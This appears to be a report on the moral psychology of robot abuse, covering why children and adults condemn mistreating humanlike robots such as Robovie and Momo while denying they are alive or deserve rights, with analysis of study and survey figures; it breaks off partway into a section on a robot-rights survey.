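# Why people object to the abuse of humanlike robots they do not believe are alive

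## What is meant by mistreatment, status and being alive

Many people object when somebody kicks, torments or humiliates a humanlike robot. Many of them also say that the robot is not alive, that its owner may sell it, and that it should not have the rights people have. Both children and adults often give this combination of answers. It seems puzzling because people usually explain why cruelty is wrong by pointing to the victim. How puzzling it is depends on what people mean by each answer.

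Consider one viewer of one video. Ngo (2025), in *China’s humanoid robot withstands martial arts kicks in viral ‘violence test’ video*, describes a clip from a laboratory at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. A G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, slips on a carpet, springs back up and then takes about nine strong kicks from a demonstrator. It sways and sometimes loses its footing, but regains its balance each time. The robot is 1.32 metres tall and weighs 35 kilograms. Robot makers commonly run tests of this kind to check balance and durability. Suppose that the viewer knows this and still dislikes what the demonstrator did. Five questions would bring out what the viewer thinks:

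1. Is the robot alive?
2. Does it feel anything?
3. Was the kick wrong?
4. If it was wrong, whom did it wrong?
5. May the owner sell the robot, or make it work without pay?

### Being alive and being able to feel

In biology, "alive" describes things that grow, feed and reproduce. A G1 does none of this, so the first question is easy to answer in that sense. In everyday talk, the word can also mean something looser, closer to "there is somebody in there". A viewer who says "it's only a machine, it isn't alive" may mean either, and the difference matters for the second question.

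That question is about sentience, the capacity to feel things such as pain or pleasure. Being biologically alive does not guarantee sentience. An oak is alive, but few people think it feels anything. People dispute whether something could feel without being alive, and robots are the obvious candidates. The definitions of life and sentience do not rule it out. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that sentience is one of several properties that come in degrees, so the answer need not be a plain yes or no.

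Psychologists use the term mind perception for how much mind people see in something, which is a separate matter from how much it has. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) divides mind perception into experience and agency. Experience includes capacities such as hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy. Agency includes self-control, memory, planning, communication and thought. A person can see much of one and little of the other, for example by thinking that a robot plans its steps but feels nothing when it falls. The second of the five questions concerns only experience.

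Anthropomorphism is a wider term. *Social Cognition Unbound* (Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo, 2010) uses it for attributing human characteristics to nonhuman agents, from wrathful gods to fickle computers. *On seeing human* (2007) defines it similarly, listing characteristics, motivations, intentions and emotions. Robotics researchers also use "anthropomorphic" to describe a robot's appearance. In *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, Banks (2021) applies it to robots that look human, as opposed to spider-like or plainly mechanical ones. A G1 is anthropomorphic in this second sense, whatever anyone believes about its inner life.

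It is often hard to tell from a remark about a robot how much of a mind the speaker thinks it has. Futurism's *OK, should we start worrying?* quotes one person who watched the Shenzhen video as commenting, "It looks like it doesn't like falling." The viewer may have believed this about the robot, but could equally have been describing how the movement looked, much as someone might say that a car does not like cold mornings.

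### Wrong, and wrong to whom

To answer the third question, a person must make a mistreatment judgement, which means judging that a way of treating something is wrong, whatever the thing is. People often make such judgements about objects. Someone can condemn a vandal for smashing a gravestone without believing that the stone felt anything.

Some complaints about robot-kicking are not mistreatment judgements. For example, Ngo quotes a joke that the demonstrator will be "the first to go" when the AI overlords come. Taken literally, the joke means that the man was imprudent, but not necessarily that he did anything wrong.

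Question four depends on the idea of moral standing, which philosophers also call moral status. A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, and not only for the sake of others. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an animal, which has standing if there is at least some reason to avoid its suffering on its own account, regardless of the consequences for other beings. A fingernail has no standing, so nobody needs a reason to cut one and throw it away. A moral patient is a being or thing that others can wrong, while a moral agent is one whose own actions can be right or wrong. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent.

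Banks separates three questions that the phrase "robots as moral patients" can conflate: whether a robot has properties that would make it a patient, whether people ought to give it moral consideration, and whether people perceive it as a patient. Psychological research can answer the third question without answering the other two, so even if every viewer of the video saw the robot as a victim, it might not be one.

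If the robot is a moral patient, kicking it without good reason is a direct wrong, because it wrongs the robot itself. An indirect wrong is wrong for some other reason. The kick might damage somebody else's property, upset a child who is watching, or make the kicker more callous. Kant objected to cruelty to animals for the last of these reasons.

The most ordinary of these reasons is that the robot is someone else's property, but in many videos this does not apply. TweakTown's *Engineers demonstrate how to spartan kick their humanoid robot* describes Unitree's own engineers running at a G1 and kicking it to the ground, so no property is damaged without the owner's consent. A viewer who still objects must have another reason, though perhaps not one they can name.

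How strongly people object to an act is a poor guide to whether they think its target can be wronged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring a being's moral status from how wrong an act is, or from how strong the reasons against it are. It may be worse for a parent to kill his own child than to kill a stranger's, yet the two children have the same status. Similarly, a viewer could condemn kicking a robot more strongly than swatting a fly and consistently hold that only the fly can be wronged.

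### Partial and equal standing

The fifth question asks for a status judgement, which is a judgement about what people owe a thing in its own right, such as liberty, pay, a vote or equality with people. The question is also practical, since robots are on sale. International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026) lists a G1 at $13,500 and NEO, a household humanoid from 1X, which customers can order for $20,000 or rent for $499 a month.

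Questions four and five are separate because something can have moral standing without having the standing of a person. Most people see animals this way. They think that tormenting a dog wrongs the dog, but also that a breeder may sell it and a farmer may make it herd sheep without wages. Hardly anyone thinks it should have the right to vote.

Philosophers have described several forms of such partial standing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reasons that protect a being might be weaker, so that more things override them. Fewer kinds of reason might also apply, so that there is, for example, a reason not to harm a being but no reason to treat it fairly. Or a being might be protected from some kinds of interference but not others, as when someone thinks it wrong to cause a chicken pain but not wrong to kill it. A viewer who objects, for the robot's own sake, to kicking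 it but has no objection to selling it would be applying this last pattern to a machine.

Some people think standing does not come in degrees. Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* calls this view "unitarian" and counts the philosopher Peter Singer among those who hold it. A unitarian can still treat a dog and a person very differently, because they have different things to lose. For example, a dog has no use for a vote. By the same reasoning, a unitarian could sell a robot that could feel pain, provided that the sale itself took nothing from the robot that mattered to it.

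Prisoners also have protection without full rights, but few people would say that they have only a dog's standing. A prisoner loses his liberty and, in some countries, his vote, and some prison systems require him to work for little or no pay. He remains a person and the moral equal of his guards, who may not beat him, and the state has to justify each restriction. A seven-year-old also usually counts as having full standing, though adults may make many decisions for her. So denying people a legal right does not by itself show that someone thinks less of them. A respondent who says that robots should not vote may be judging their standing or only whether they should vote.

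The five questions therefore cover three claims that a person can deny: that the robot is alive, that it can feel, and that it has equal standing with people. An oak, for example, is alive but presumably feels nothing. A dog is alive and feels, but most people do not regard it as an equal. If someone built a robot that could feel, it would be sentient without being biologically alive, and people could still dispute its standing.

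### Which answers fit together

Each row of the following table begins with a viewer who says that the robot is not alive.

| Does it feel? | Was the kick wrong? | Whom did it wrong? | May the owner sell it? | Are the answers consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nobody | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Other people, or nobody in particular | Yes | Yes: the wrong is indirect |
| Yes | Yes | The robot | Yes | Yes, if a thing can feel without being alive and its standing does not rule out sale |
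| No | Yes | The robot | Yes | Only if standing can rest on something other than feeling |
| Yes | Yes | The robot, which is the equal of a person | Yes | No, given that nobody may sell a person |
| No | No | The robot | Yes | No: an act that wrongs something is wrong |

Someone who says that a robot is not alive, that kicking it was wrong, and that its owner may sell it has not necessarily contradicted themselves. Those are three of the five answers, and whether the person's view is consistent depends on the other two, which are whether the robot can feel and whom the kick wronged.

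The easiest way to make the viewer's answers consistent is to treat the wrong as indirect, meaning that the abuse is wrong for some reason other than what it does to the robot. The viewer can then deny that the robot has any inner life or standing. But that other reason has to be true. If the viewer objects that kicking robots makes people cruel, and it does not, the answers are still consistent but the objection loses its support.

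A viewer can also say that the robot feels although it is not alive. This is consistent if he means "alive" in the biological sense, but contradictory if "not alive" means that there is nobody in there to feel anything. If a survey's only question is "Is it alive?", researchers cannot tell which sense a viewer has in mind.

The fourth row is the hardest to defend. Here the viewer says that the robot feels nothing and that the kick still wronged it. Many people believe that only a being with feelings can be wronged, and they must give up one of those two answers. Some philosophers reject that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people raise questions of standing even about mountains and landscapes, and it describes theories on which full standing rests on sophisticated capacities such as setting ends by reasoning. A viewer impressed by a robot's planning might adopt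 such a theory. It would be hard to reconcile with the fifth answer, though, because on Kant's version any being with the capacity has full standing, and there is no lesser grade that would let an owner sell it.

### Sympathy, condemnation and support for a rule

"Concern for robots" can mean feeling sympathy for a robot, judging that the person who mistreated it acted wrongly, or supporting a rule against such mistreatment. Researchers often measure one of these responses and discuss the results as though they had measured another.

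People can feel sympathy without condemning anyone. The writer at TweakTown calls the G1 "the poor robot" in an article that treats kicking it as fun, and film audiences cry over characters without blaming anyone. People can also condemn an act without feeling much sympathy, as when someone finds the kicker's enjoyment ugly and gives no thought to the machine. In 2016, Boston Dynamics released a video of a man pushing its humanoid robot Atlas with a hockey stick, and people on Twitter called it bullying (Darrow, 2016, *Robot Lovers Say ‘Stop the Abuse!’*). The word implies blame, but one of the tweets wished readers a happy bully awareness day, and it is hard to say how serious that tweet was.

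Supporting a rule against an act is also different from thinking the act is wrong. Most people think it is wrong to break a promise to a friend but would not want the police involved. A shop manager may forbid customers to shove the display robot because it is expensive and might fall on someone. So a respondent who favours a law against robot abuse may not believe that robots can be wronged, or even that every act the law forbids would be wrong without it.

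### Humanlike robots in 2026

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counts a robot as humanoid if it looks like a human and operates autonomously in an environment designed for humans, whether or not it has legs. By that definition, companies sold around 7,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 for industrial and professional service use, according to The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). By comparison, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots that year, and manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots (IFR, 2026).

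Other counts are higher, though humanoids are still rare by any of them. Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026) puts 2025 production at over 20,000, and International Business Times puts shipments at 13,317. The counts cover different things. The IFR leaves out consumer and military humanoids, and a factory can build a robot in one year and sell it in the next.

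Few of them do ordinary work. Wiley Industry News reports that only about 10 per cent were in real-world use, mostly in small trials, and lists research, data collection and entertainment as the main applications. Carmakers are piloting a handful or a few dozen robots per plant. Warehouses use some, and a few households are trying them out.

The public is more likely to see a humanoid as a performer or an attraction. The Indian Express' *'One software update away from Terminator'* (2026) mentions fashion runways, martial arts displays and ceremonial roles as Buddhist monks, and describes a dancing robot that accidentally kicked a child in the stomach in front of a crowd. In a Russian electronics shop, a man pushed a humanoid, which then appeared to kick him. Ameesha S's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store* (2026) reports that some viewers of the footage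 said the machine was defending itself, while others asked whether somebody was controlling it remotely. Because so few humanoids are in homes and workplaces, most people probably know them from clips like these and form their opinions about kicking robots without ever having been near one.

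## What children said after a robot was shut in a closet

Children have given some of the most detailed answers to questions like these. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) let 90 children spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot, put the robot in a closet while it objected, then interviewed each child for 50 minutes. The children were 9, 12 or 15 years old, with 30 in each age group and equal numbers of girls and boys. The researchers recruited them through the University of Washington, and most were white.

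### The session

Robovie is a research robot from a Japanese institute. It has two arms, a head with moving eyes, and wheels. It can run by itself, but in this study a hidden operator controlled it so that it could do more than a robot of the time could alone, and so that every child would have nearly the same session. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method, and it depends on participants thinking that the robot is acting by itself.

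Robovie greeted the child by name and shook hands. It showed the child an aquarium and talked about coral. It disagreed with the experimenter about where one coral came from, and the experimenter conceded that Robovie was right. It asked for help with a ball that was in its way. It complimented the child's shoes but wrongly called them orange, and apologised for not seeing colours well. After a game of I Spy, it asked for a hug, and 94% of the children gave it one.

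They had started another round, with Robovie guessing, when a second experimenter came in and told Robovie that it would have to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it had not had enough chances to guess. The experimenter answered that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie said that it did matter and that the remark hurt its feelings. The experimenter led it away by the arm. At the closet door, Robovie said that it was scared, that the closet was dark and that it would be all by itself.

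### A robot, a person and a broom

In Kahn and colleagues' interview, 54% of the children said that it was not all right to shut Robovie in the closet, and 98% said that it would not be all right to do the same to a person. Every child said that it would be all right to shut a broom in the closet.

A child who says an act is "not all right" may mean only that it was rude or against the rules, for example, so the researchers also applied a stricter test. To pass, a child had to say that the act was not all right, say that it would still not be all right in a distant country where people did it all the time, and give a reason about fairness to Robovie or its well-being. Only 31% passed. But only 74% passed when the question was about a person, and surely more of the children than that had a moral objection to shutting a person in a closet. The test evidently misses some moral judgements, so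 the true figure for Robovie is probably higher than 31%.

The children minded the interrupted game more than the closet, and 73% said that it was not all right to have stopped Robovie's turn. When the interviewer reminded them of Robovie's complaint, 88% agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues take this to mean that the children thought the interruption was unfair to Robovie, and not merely an unfair situation. The 88% may be a little high, because the complaint included the claim that Robovie had not had enough chances to guess, and a child could agree with that as a fact about the game. The team's *Coding Manual for the “Robovie, You Need to Go into the Closet Now!” Study* (2010) lists a matching question about interrupting a person, but the article gives no figures for it, so the children's answers about Robovie can't be compared with their answers about a person.

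When asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% of the children said yes, 48% said no, and 38% would not choose. One child in the last group called it "half living, half not", an answer that has led some psychologists to propose a new category for robots. More of the children thought Robovie had a mind: 79% said it was intelligent and 60% said it had feelings.

Few of the children gave Robovie the status of a person. Only 14% said a person could not own it, and only 11% said a person could not sell it. A third would have let it vote in a US presidential election, and 42% said it should receive pay if it taught people about coral all day. The table gives the percentages for the main answers by age.

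| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| Not all right to put it in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| Not all right to stop its turn | 70 | 93 | 57 | 73 |
| Agreed with its complaint of unfairness | 90 | 100 | 73 | 88 |
| A person cannot own it | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| A person cannot sell it | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| It should have a vote | 53 | 27 | 20 | 33 |
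| It should receive pay | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |

### What the totals prove about individual children

Kahn and colleagues published a total for each question, but not how many children gave each combination of answers. The totals are still high enough to show that many of the children who thought Robovie's treatment unfair also said that the robot was not living.

Among 100 children answering in these proportions, 88 would agree that the interruption was unfair and 48 would say that Robovie was not living. Even if all 12 who did not agree were among those 48, the other 36 would have given both answers. In general, if *a* per cent of a group gave one answer and *b* per cent gave another, at least *a* + *b* − 100 per cent gave both. For three answers, the minimum is the sum of the three percentages minus 200.

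| Answers given by the same child | Sum | At least |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair; not living | 88 + 48 − 100 | 36% |
| Unfair; did not deny that a person can own it | 88 + 86 − 100 | 74% |
| Unfair; not living; did not deny that a person can own it | 88 + 48 + 86 − 200 | 22% |
| Closet not all right; did not deny that a person can own it | 54 + 86 − 100 | 40% |
| Closet not all right; not living | 54 + 48 − 100 | 2% |

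The third row is the combination that this report is about, and at least a fifth of the children gave it.

These figures are minimums, and the real ones may be much higher. At least three in four of the children who said that Robovie was not living agreed that it had a fair complaint. We can conclude almost nothing similar from the closet question, because anywhere from 2% to 48% of all the children could have both objected to the closet and said that Robovie was not living.

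The sums are valid only if the same children answered both questions in each pair, which is nearly but probably not exactly true. Some of the published percentages by age cannot come from a full group of 30. For example, 12% of 12-year-olds said that a person could not sell Robovie, but no whole number of children out of 30 comes to 12%. A few answers must have been missing, so the minimums could be off by a few percentage points. "Did not deny" includes children who were undecided about ownership as well as those who accepted it.

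The same method is relevant to the view that the last section called the hardest to defend, that the robot feels nothing but somebody still wronged it. Since 88% of the children agreed with Robovie's complaint and 40% did not say that it had feelings, at least 28% must have done both (88 + 40 − 100). Some of them may have been unsure about its feelings, so they may not all have believed that it felt nothing.

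Kahn and colleagues also grouped the children by their answers to all the questions. Most children who scored high on moral concern for Robovie also scored high on seeing it as a mind and as a companion. The exception was a group of eight who averaged 10.3 out of 14 on the moral questions, but only 1.6 out of 4 on the mental ones and 2.9 out of 6 on the social ones. Four of the eight were 15 years old.

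These eight children are not a pure case of concern without belief in a mind, because their average on the mental questions was not zero, and that scale gave a point for saying that Robovie was intelligent or was interested in the aquarium. It is also unclear how much moral status they gave Robovie. Only four of the 14 moral questions concerned owning, selling, voting and pay, so a child could score 10 without granting Robovie any rights in those areas. The statistical method also always divides people into groups, whether or not distinct kinds of people exist.

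### When the owners are aliens

In the last part of the interview, most of the children objected to how Robovie was treated, although their answers about ownership had seemed clearly to deny it status. They were asked to imagine that aliens had come to Earth and found no people, only robots like Robovie. The aliens, who had never dealt with robots, put Robovie in a warehouse for a few years while they thought about what to do, and 72% of the children said this was not all right. The same percentage objected when the aliens then made Robovie their maid and worker. When the aliens got tired of Robovie, 63% said it was not all right to sell it to other aliens, and in another version 79% said it was not all right to crush it and recycle the material.

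Of the children, 11% said that a person could not sell Robovie, and 63% objected when aliens sold it. Since the other 89% did not say that a person could not sell it, at least 52% of the children (63 + 89 − 100) objected to the aliens' sale without ruling out a sale by a person.

Part of the gap may come from the wording. "Can a person own Robovie?" could be a question of fact, and a child who assumed that Robovie belonged to the laboratory would say yes. The alien questions asked whether something was "all right". The story also changes more than the owner, because the aliens have already locked Robovie up and put it to work by the time they sell it. A child may object to all of this treatment, not just the sale. Or she may think that Robovie can belong to the people who made it or paid for it, but not to aliens who merely found it. Answers about aliens selling a broom would have helped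 to separate these possibilities, but Kahn and colleagues report none.

Most of the children accepted that people could own and sell Robovie, but more than half objected when somebody else did the selling. The researchers' conclusion that the children did not think Robovie was entitled to its own liberty is therefore too strong.

The questions about voting and pay are better evidence that the children denied Robovie equal standing, because they were about what *should* happen. But the children could have had other reasons for their answers. Robovie had told them that it came from Japan, which is a reason it shouldn't vote in an American election, and the children couldn't vote either.

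### What the children had heard from the robot

Sixty percent of the children said that Robovie had feelings, but Robovie had just told them that its feelings were hurt and that it was scared. No child saw it go into the closet in silence, so the study cannot separate what children think about robots from their readiness to believe one that has been friendly to them. The children had also heard the second experimenter call Robovie just a robot, but most of them sided with Robovie. Kahn and colleagues were uneasy about this, and point out that when designers make robots claim human qualities, the robots are claiming something they do not have and perhaps never can.

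Robovie's hidden operator is another source of doubt, because a child who thought that a person was speaking through the robot would have an ordinary reason to think that nobody should be rude to it. At the end, the interviewer mentioned a child who thought that somebody at a nearby computer was controlling Robovie, and asked whether that child was right. Although the question was worded in a way that encouraged agreement, 81% said no. The other 19% may have suspected that there was an operator.

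The children might also have been playing along. The psychologist Herbert Clark has argued that people treat robots like characters in a play, becoming absorbed in their lives while knowing they aren't real. Kahn and colleagues reply that the children stood by their answers for about an hour, even when the interviewer challenged them to explain themselves. They also cite a 2010 dissertation by Rachel Severson, who asked children whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur called Pleo could feel. Children admitted to pretending about a stuffed dog, but not about Pleo. This is decent evidence against simple make-believe.

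In the interview, children gave much the same reasons against shutting Robovie in a closet as against shutting a person in one. They appealed to welfare about equally often (50% for Robovie and 55% for the person), but to fairness more often for Robovie (35% against 10%).

The study is less useful for finding out what children would do. When Robovie pleaded at the closet door, only 1% of the children gave a brief verbal response and 3% a longer one. The rest may still have cared, since few children will contradict an adult in a laboratory. But the objections came later, when an adult asked for them.

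### A toy robot and a book

Solace Shen, one of the researchers on the Robovie study, later ran a similar study with a robot that families could buy. In *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, Shen (2015) tested 120 children, 60 aged 8 or 9 and 60 aged 14 or 15. Half met RoboMe, a toy about 12 inches tall with an iPhone for a face. The other half met only the iPhone on a stand, with the same face, voice and program. Both were called Momo.

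Momo ran without a hidden operator. It told a joke, danced if it had a body, and often misunderstood what children said. Shen made sure each child saw it fail at least twice. After about eight minutes, an assistant came in to fetch a book and asked Momo, "How are you?" Momo answered as if asked its age. The assistant tried five times, grew more and more irritated, hit Momo on the head with the book and left. Momo looked dazed and reported memory corruption and data loss, but did not say that it was scared or that its feelings were hurt.

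The interview then covered Momo, a person, a pet and a basic mobile phone. The strict test in the table below is close to the one in the Robovie study. To pass, a child had to say that the act was wrong even where people commonly do it, and give a reason about the thing itself, such as its welfare or emotions. The figures are percentages of the children who met the robot with a body, with the 8- and 9-year-olds first and the 14- and 15-year-olds second.

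| | Momo | Person | Pet | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not all right to hit it | 100 / 90 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 70 / 47 |
| Passed the strict test | 93 / 43 | 100 / 97 | 100 / 100 | 3 / 0 |
| Not all right to own and sell it | 7 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 3 / 7 | 0 / 0 |
| Not all right to experiment on it | 55 / 3 | 100 / 100 | 90 / 67 | 10 / 0 |

In Shen's study, 57 of the 60 children said that it was not all right to hit Momo, and only two objected to owning and selling it. At least 55 children, or 92%, therefore condemned the hit without objecting to ownership. Counting only those who passed the strict test, the figure is at least 39 of the 60, or 65%. Shen also asked whether owning and selling Momo was "all right", which removes the ambiguity in the Robovie question. Almost none objected, so the children's acceptance of human ownership does not seem to have resulted from the question's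 wording.

But nearly all of the children also thought it acceptable to own and sell a pet, and none thought it all right to hit one. So a child who says that people may own a robot does not necessarily think little of it. The younger children gave nearly the same answers about Momo as about a pet, except that more of them would let scientists experiment on Momo.

Among the younger children, 70% said it was not all right to hit a phone, as did 47% of the older ones, though hardly any of them thought this wronged the phone. They presumably had the phone's owner in mind. Some children thought about Momo in the same way. Across both versions of Momo, 60 children failed the strict test, but 36 of them still rated the hit at 5 or more on a nine-point scale of seriousness. All 36 had given reasons about people, most often the material loss to somebody. In the terms of the last section, these children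 saw an indirect wrong, while those who passed the strict test saw a direct one.

Children were much more likely to pass the strict test when Momo had a body. Among those who met the robot, 93% of the younger children and 43% of the older ones passed, compared with 47% and 17% of those who met Momo only as a face on a phone. Both versions had the same face and voice and reported the same damage, so the gap cannot come from what Momo said.

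Some children had worked out their own view of how a machine could have feelings. A 14-year-old said of robots like Momo that even if "this code is making them feel sad, then they are still sad". Shen calls this artificial emotion. Among those who passed the strict test for the robot, 36% of the younger children and 54% of the older ones appealed to it. Some of them thought that programmed feelings were real, while others were not sure that Momo felt anything but thought that looking hurt was enough. The first group can consistently say that Momo is a machine and that the assistant wronged it, but the second needs a further argument for why appearances should matter.

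### Why older children object less

In almost all of these studies, older children show less concern for the robot. On the 14 moral questions about Robovie, the 9-year-olds averaged 8.3, the 12-year-olds 8.9 and the 15-year-olds 5.6. Fourteen of the thirty 15-year-olds were in the group that scored low on nearly everything, compared with six of the 9-year-olds and five of the 12-year-olds. The other 15-year-olds answered much as the younger children did. Still, 73% of all the 15-year-olds agreed with Robovie's complaint.

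Shen reports similar results for robots shaped like animals. In one study of the robot dog AIBO, concern fell with age, from 86% among 7- to 9-year-olds to 64% among 13- to 15-year-olds. In Severson's work with the robot dinosaur, 42% of 7-year-olds, 52% of 10-year-olds and only 12% of adults passed the strict test when asked about hitting it.

Older children may know more about robots and see that being programmed limits what a robot can suffer. They may also be less swayed by seeing somebody hit something. A third possibility Shen raises is that a toy as crude as Momo could not win over a 14-year-old. This fits Momo better than Robovie, which had a human operator and was far more capable. Owning or using more phones, computers and robots made no significant difference to whether a child passed the strict test.

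In *Developmental changes in perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2021) told children and adults stories in which a boy called Matt pushes Drew to the ground or calls him a mean name. Drew was a boy, a robot or a toy bear. Participants rated how much this hurt Drew, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot). On average, the 116 children, aged 4 to 13, gave the boy 2.8, the robot 2.4 and the bear 2.0, while the 157 adults gave the boy 2.3, the robot 0.8 and the bear 0.9. The adults thought the robot could plan and remember better than the bear, but this did not lead them to think it could be hurt.

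In a third experiment, researchers asked 152 children aged 4 to 9 whether what Matt did was okay. Even the youngest thought it was worst to mistreat the boy, less bad to mistreat the robot, and least bad to mistreat the bear. The gap between the boy and the robot widened with age. *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (2025), a longer report of this research with 415 children and 156 adults, found the same trend. It also found that adults overwhelmingly denied that robots have moral standing, though a person can deny this and still dislike what Matt did.

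The bear's scores are a reason to doubt the method. Probably few of the children believed that pushing a toy bear hurts it, and Reinecke and colleagues suggest that the children may have been pretending, as they do with storybooks. If so, they may have been pretending about the robot too. These children heard a story and saw pictures, whereas the children in the closet study had met the robot. The researchers add that some participants may have said "not okay" because pushing a robot could break it.

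Sommer and colleagues (2019) asked 4- to 10-year-olds about a wider range of living, nonliving and artificial things. According to Wilks and Caviola (2021), the children thought physically harming a dog was as wrong as harming a child. Reinecke and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that children give robots an intermediate moral standing, and that their concern for at least some robots falls with age.

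The decline might occur because people learn to favour their own species over both animals and robots. Caviola and Wilks (2025) gave children and adults dilemmas involving humans and monkeys, and the children were less likely to put the humans first. But learning to favour humans cannot fully explain the decline, because in Shen's study objections to hitting a pet were as strong at 14 as at 8, and only the objections to hitting Momo and the phone weakened.

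All of these studies compared children of different ages at one time, and none followed the same children as they grew up. A child who met Robovie at age 9 is now at least 25. Severson suggested that children who grow up with robots might keep their views of them into adulthood. If they do, adults who grew up without robots would be a poor guide to how these children turned out.

### Alexa and Roomba

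Robovie and Momo both had faces and talked, so children's reactions to them don't show whether a robot needs a face or speech for children to object. *Minds of Machines*, a paper by developmental psychologists at Duke University, notes that most earlier research had used robots that look and behave like people or animals, in laboratories or classrooms. The Duke team asked 127 children aged 4 to 11 about two household machines, the Alexa smart speaker and the Roomba robot vacuum, and used the small humanoid Nao as a comparison.

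Neuroscience News reports that the children thought Alexa had more humanlike thoughts and emotions than Roomba. Yet they said neither deserved to be yelled at or harmed. Children seem to object even when a device has no humanlike body and does not plead for mercy. They may also have been applying their parents' general rules against shouting and breaking things, which a child can follow whether or not she thinks a vacuum cleaner has feelings. In this study too, the older children's objections were weaker.

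## What adults tell surveys about protecting robots and giving them rights

Many adults also object to cruelty towards robots but oppose giving them rights. Most of the evidence comes from online questionnaires in which people rate short statements, usually without a robot in front of them.

Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, asked 1,270 people in the United States about 11 rights that the law might one day give to robots or AI programs. Participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They rated a statement about each right on a five-point scale, scored from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They then read cards meant to correct a misconception about legal rights, and rated all 11 again. The table gives the average ratings.

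| Right | Before the cards | After the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Against cruel punishment and treatment | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| To freedom of speech | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Under copyright law | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| To privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| To choose an occupation freely | −0.74 | −0.54 |
| To payment for work | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| To a nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 |
| To sue and be sued | −0.83 | −0.55 |
| To enter contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 |
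| To life | −0.96 | −0.67 |
| To hold assets | −0.98 | −0.66 |

(The article prints the first figure for contracts without its minus sign, which must be a slip, since Lima and colleagues describe the participants as mostly opposed.)

Protection from cruelty was the only right that people favoured on average, and only slightly. Its average rating was 0.17, where 0 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 1 means "somewhat agree". About the same average would result if 59% of people somewhat agreed and 41% somewhat disagreed.

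The right to life ranked second from the bottom. Participants disliked one version of that statement, that nobody should be able to turn off or kill robots, even more than the other versions. This resembles the partial protection, described earlier, that some people give to chickens.

### Opposing cruelty without granting a right

Lima and colleagues wrote each statement in three styles and gave each participant one of them at random. In some versions the robot was the object of the sentence, in some it was the subject, and in some the statement said outright that robots should have "the right" to something. When the statement about cruelty used the word "right", support was lower than for either of the other versions, by at least 0.389 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around their average.)

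This difference is large enough that participants were very probably against the statement, on average, when it mentioned a right. If so, the overall rating was positive only because of the other two versions. If *s* is the standard deviation and *e* is the average rating of the "right" version, each of the other two versions averaged at least *e* + 0.389*s*. If a third of the participants saw each version, the overall average was at least *e* + 0.26*s*. That average was 0.171, so *e* was at most 0.171 − 0.26*s*, which is below zero whenever *s* is more than about 0.66. The standard deviation could have been smaller than that only if more than half of the participants had chosen the middle option.

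Lima and colleagues similarly think that participants found cruelty to robots unacceptable but did not consider a right a reasonable way to prevent it. In this report's terms, these participants made a mistreatment judgement and rejected the status judgement that seemed to come with it. Some of the drop may be due to the awkward phrase "the right against cruel punishment or treatment". But the word "right" slightly raised support for paying robots and giving them copyright, so people were not simply put off by the word.

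The cards are further evidence that the two judgements are separate. Each participant read one of four sets, for about a minute and a half on average. Examples of nonhuman holders of legal rights, such as corporations and the Whanganui River in New Zealand, raised support across the 11 rights by 0.44 standard deviations. A general explanation that a legal person need not be human raised it by 0.28. Cards about scholars' disagreements over who can be a legal person raised it by 0.14, and cards about the limited rights of women, slaves and children, past or present, raised it by 0.13.

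Some of this change may not be real, because participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. All four sets of cards leaned towards rights for robots, and nobody read a neutral text. Lima and colleagues reply that the ratings all moved in the same direction, but that could also happen if participants were trying to please the researchers. The differences between the sets' results are better evidence that the cards persuaded people, because everyone rated the statements twice and only the cards varied.

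Yet none of the sets significantly changed the rating for cruelty. The average was 0.17 on a scale that goes up to 2, so it had plenty of room to rise, contrary to what Lima and colleagues suggest. A more likely explanation is that the cards were irrelevant to people's objection to cruelty. Learning that a river can be a legal person removes one reason for refusing rights to robots, but people can dislike cruelty to robots without a view on who can be a legal person.

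Participants on Mechanical Turk were younger and more liberal than Americans in general, and both traits were associated with more support for robots. To check the results, the researchers asked the same questions of 164 people chosen to match the US population by age, gender and region. This group ranked the rights in much the same order. Before reading the cards, they came closest to the larger sample in their answers about cruelty.

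### Abuse, electricity and updates

In *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (2022), De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks asked 439 people in the United States, Europe and Asia to rate 20 possible rights for robots on a seven-point scale from oppose to favour. They adapted most of the rights from human-rights treaties, corporate law and a draft declaration on animal rights. For example, the right to food became access to energy, the right to health became updates and maintenance, and protection from torture became a right not to suffer abuse.

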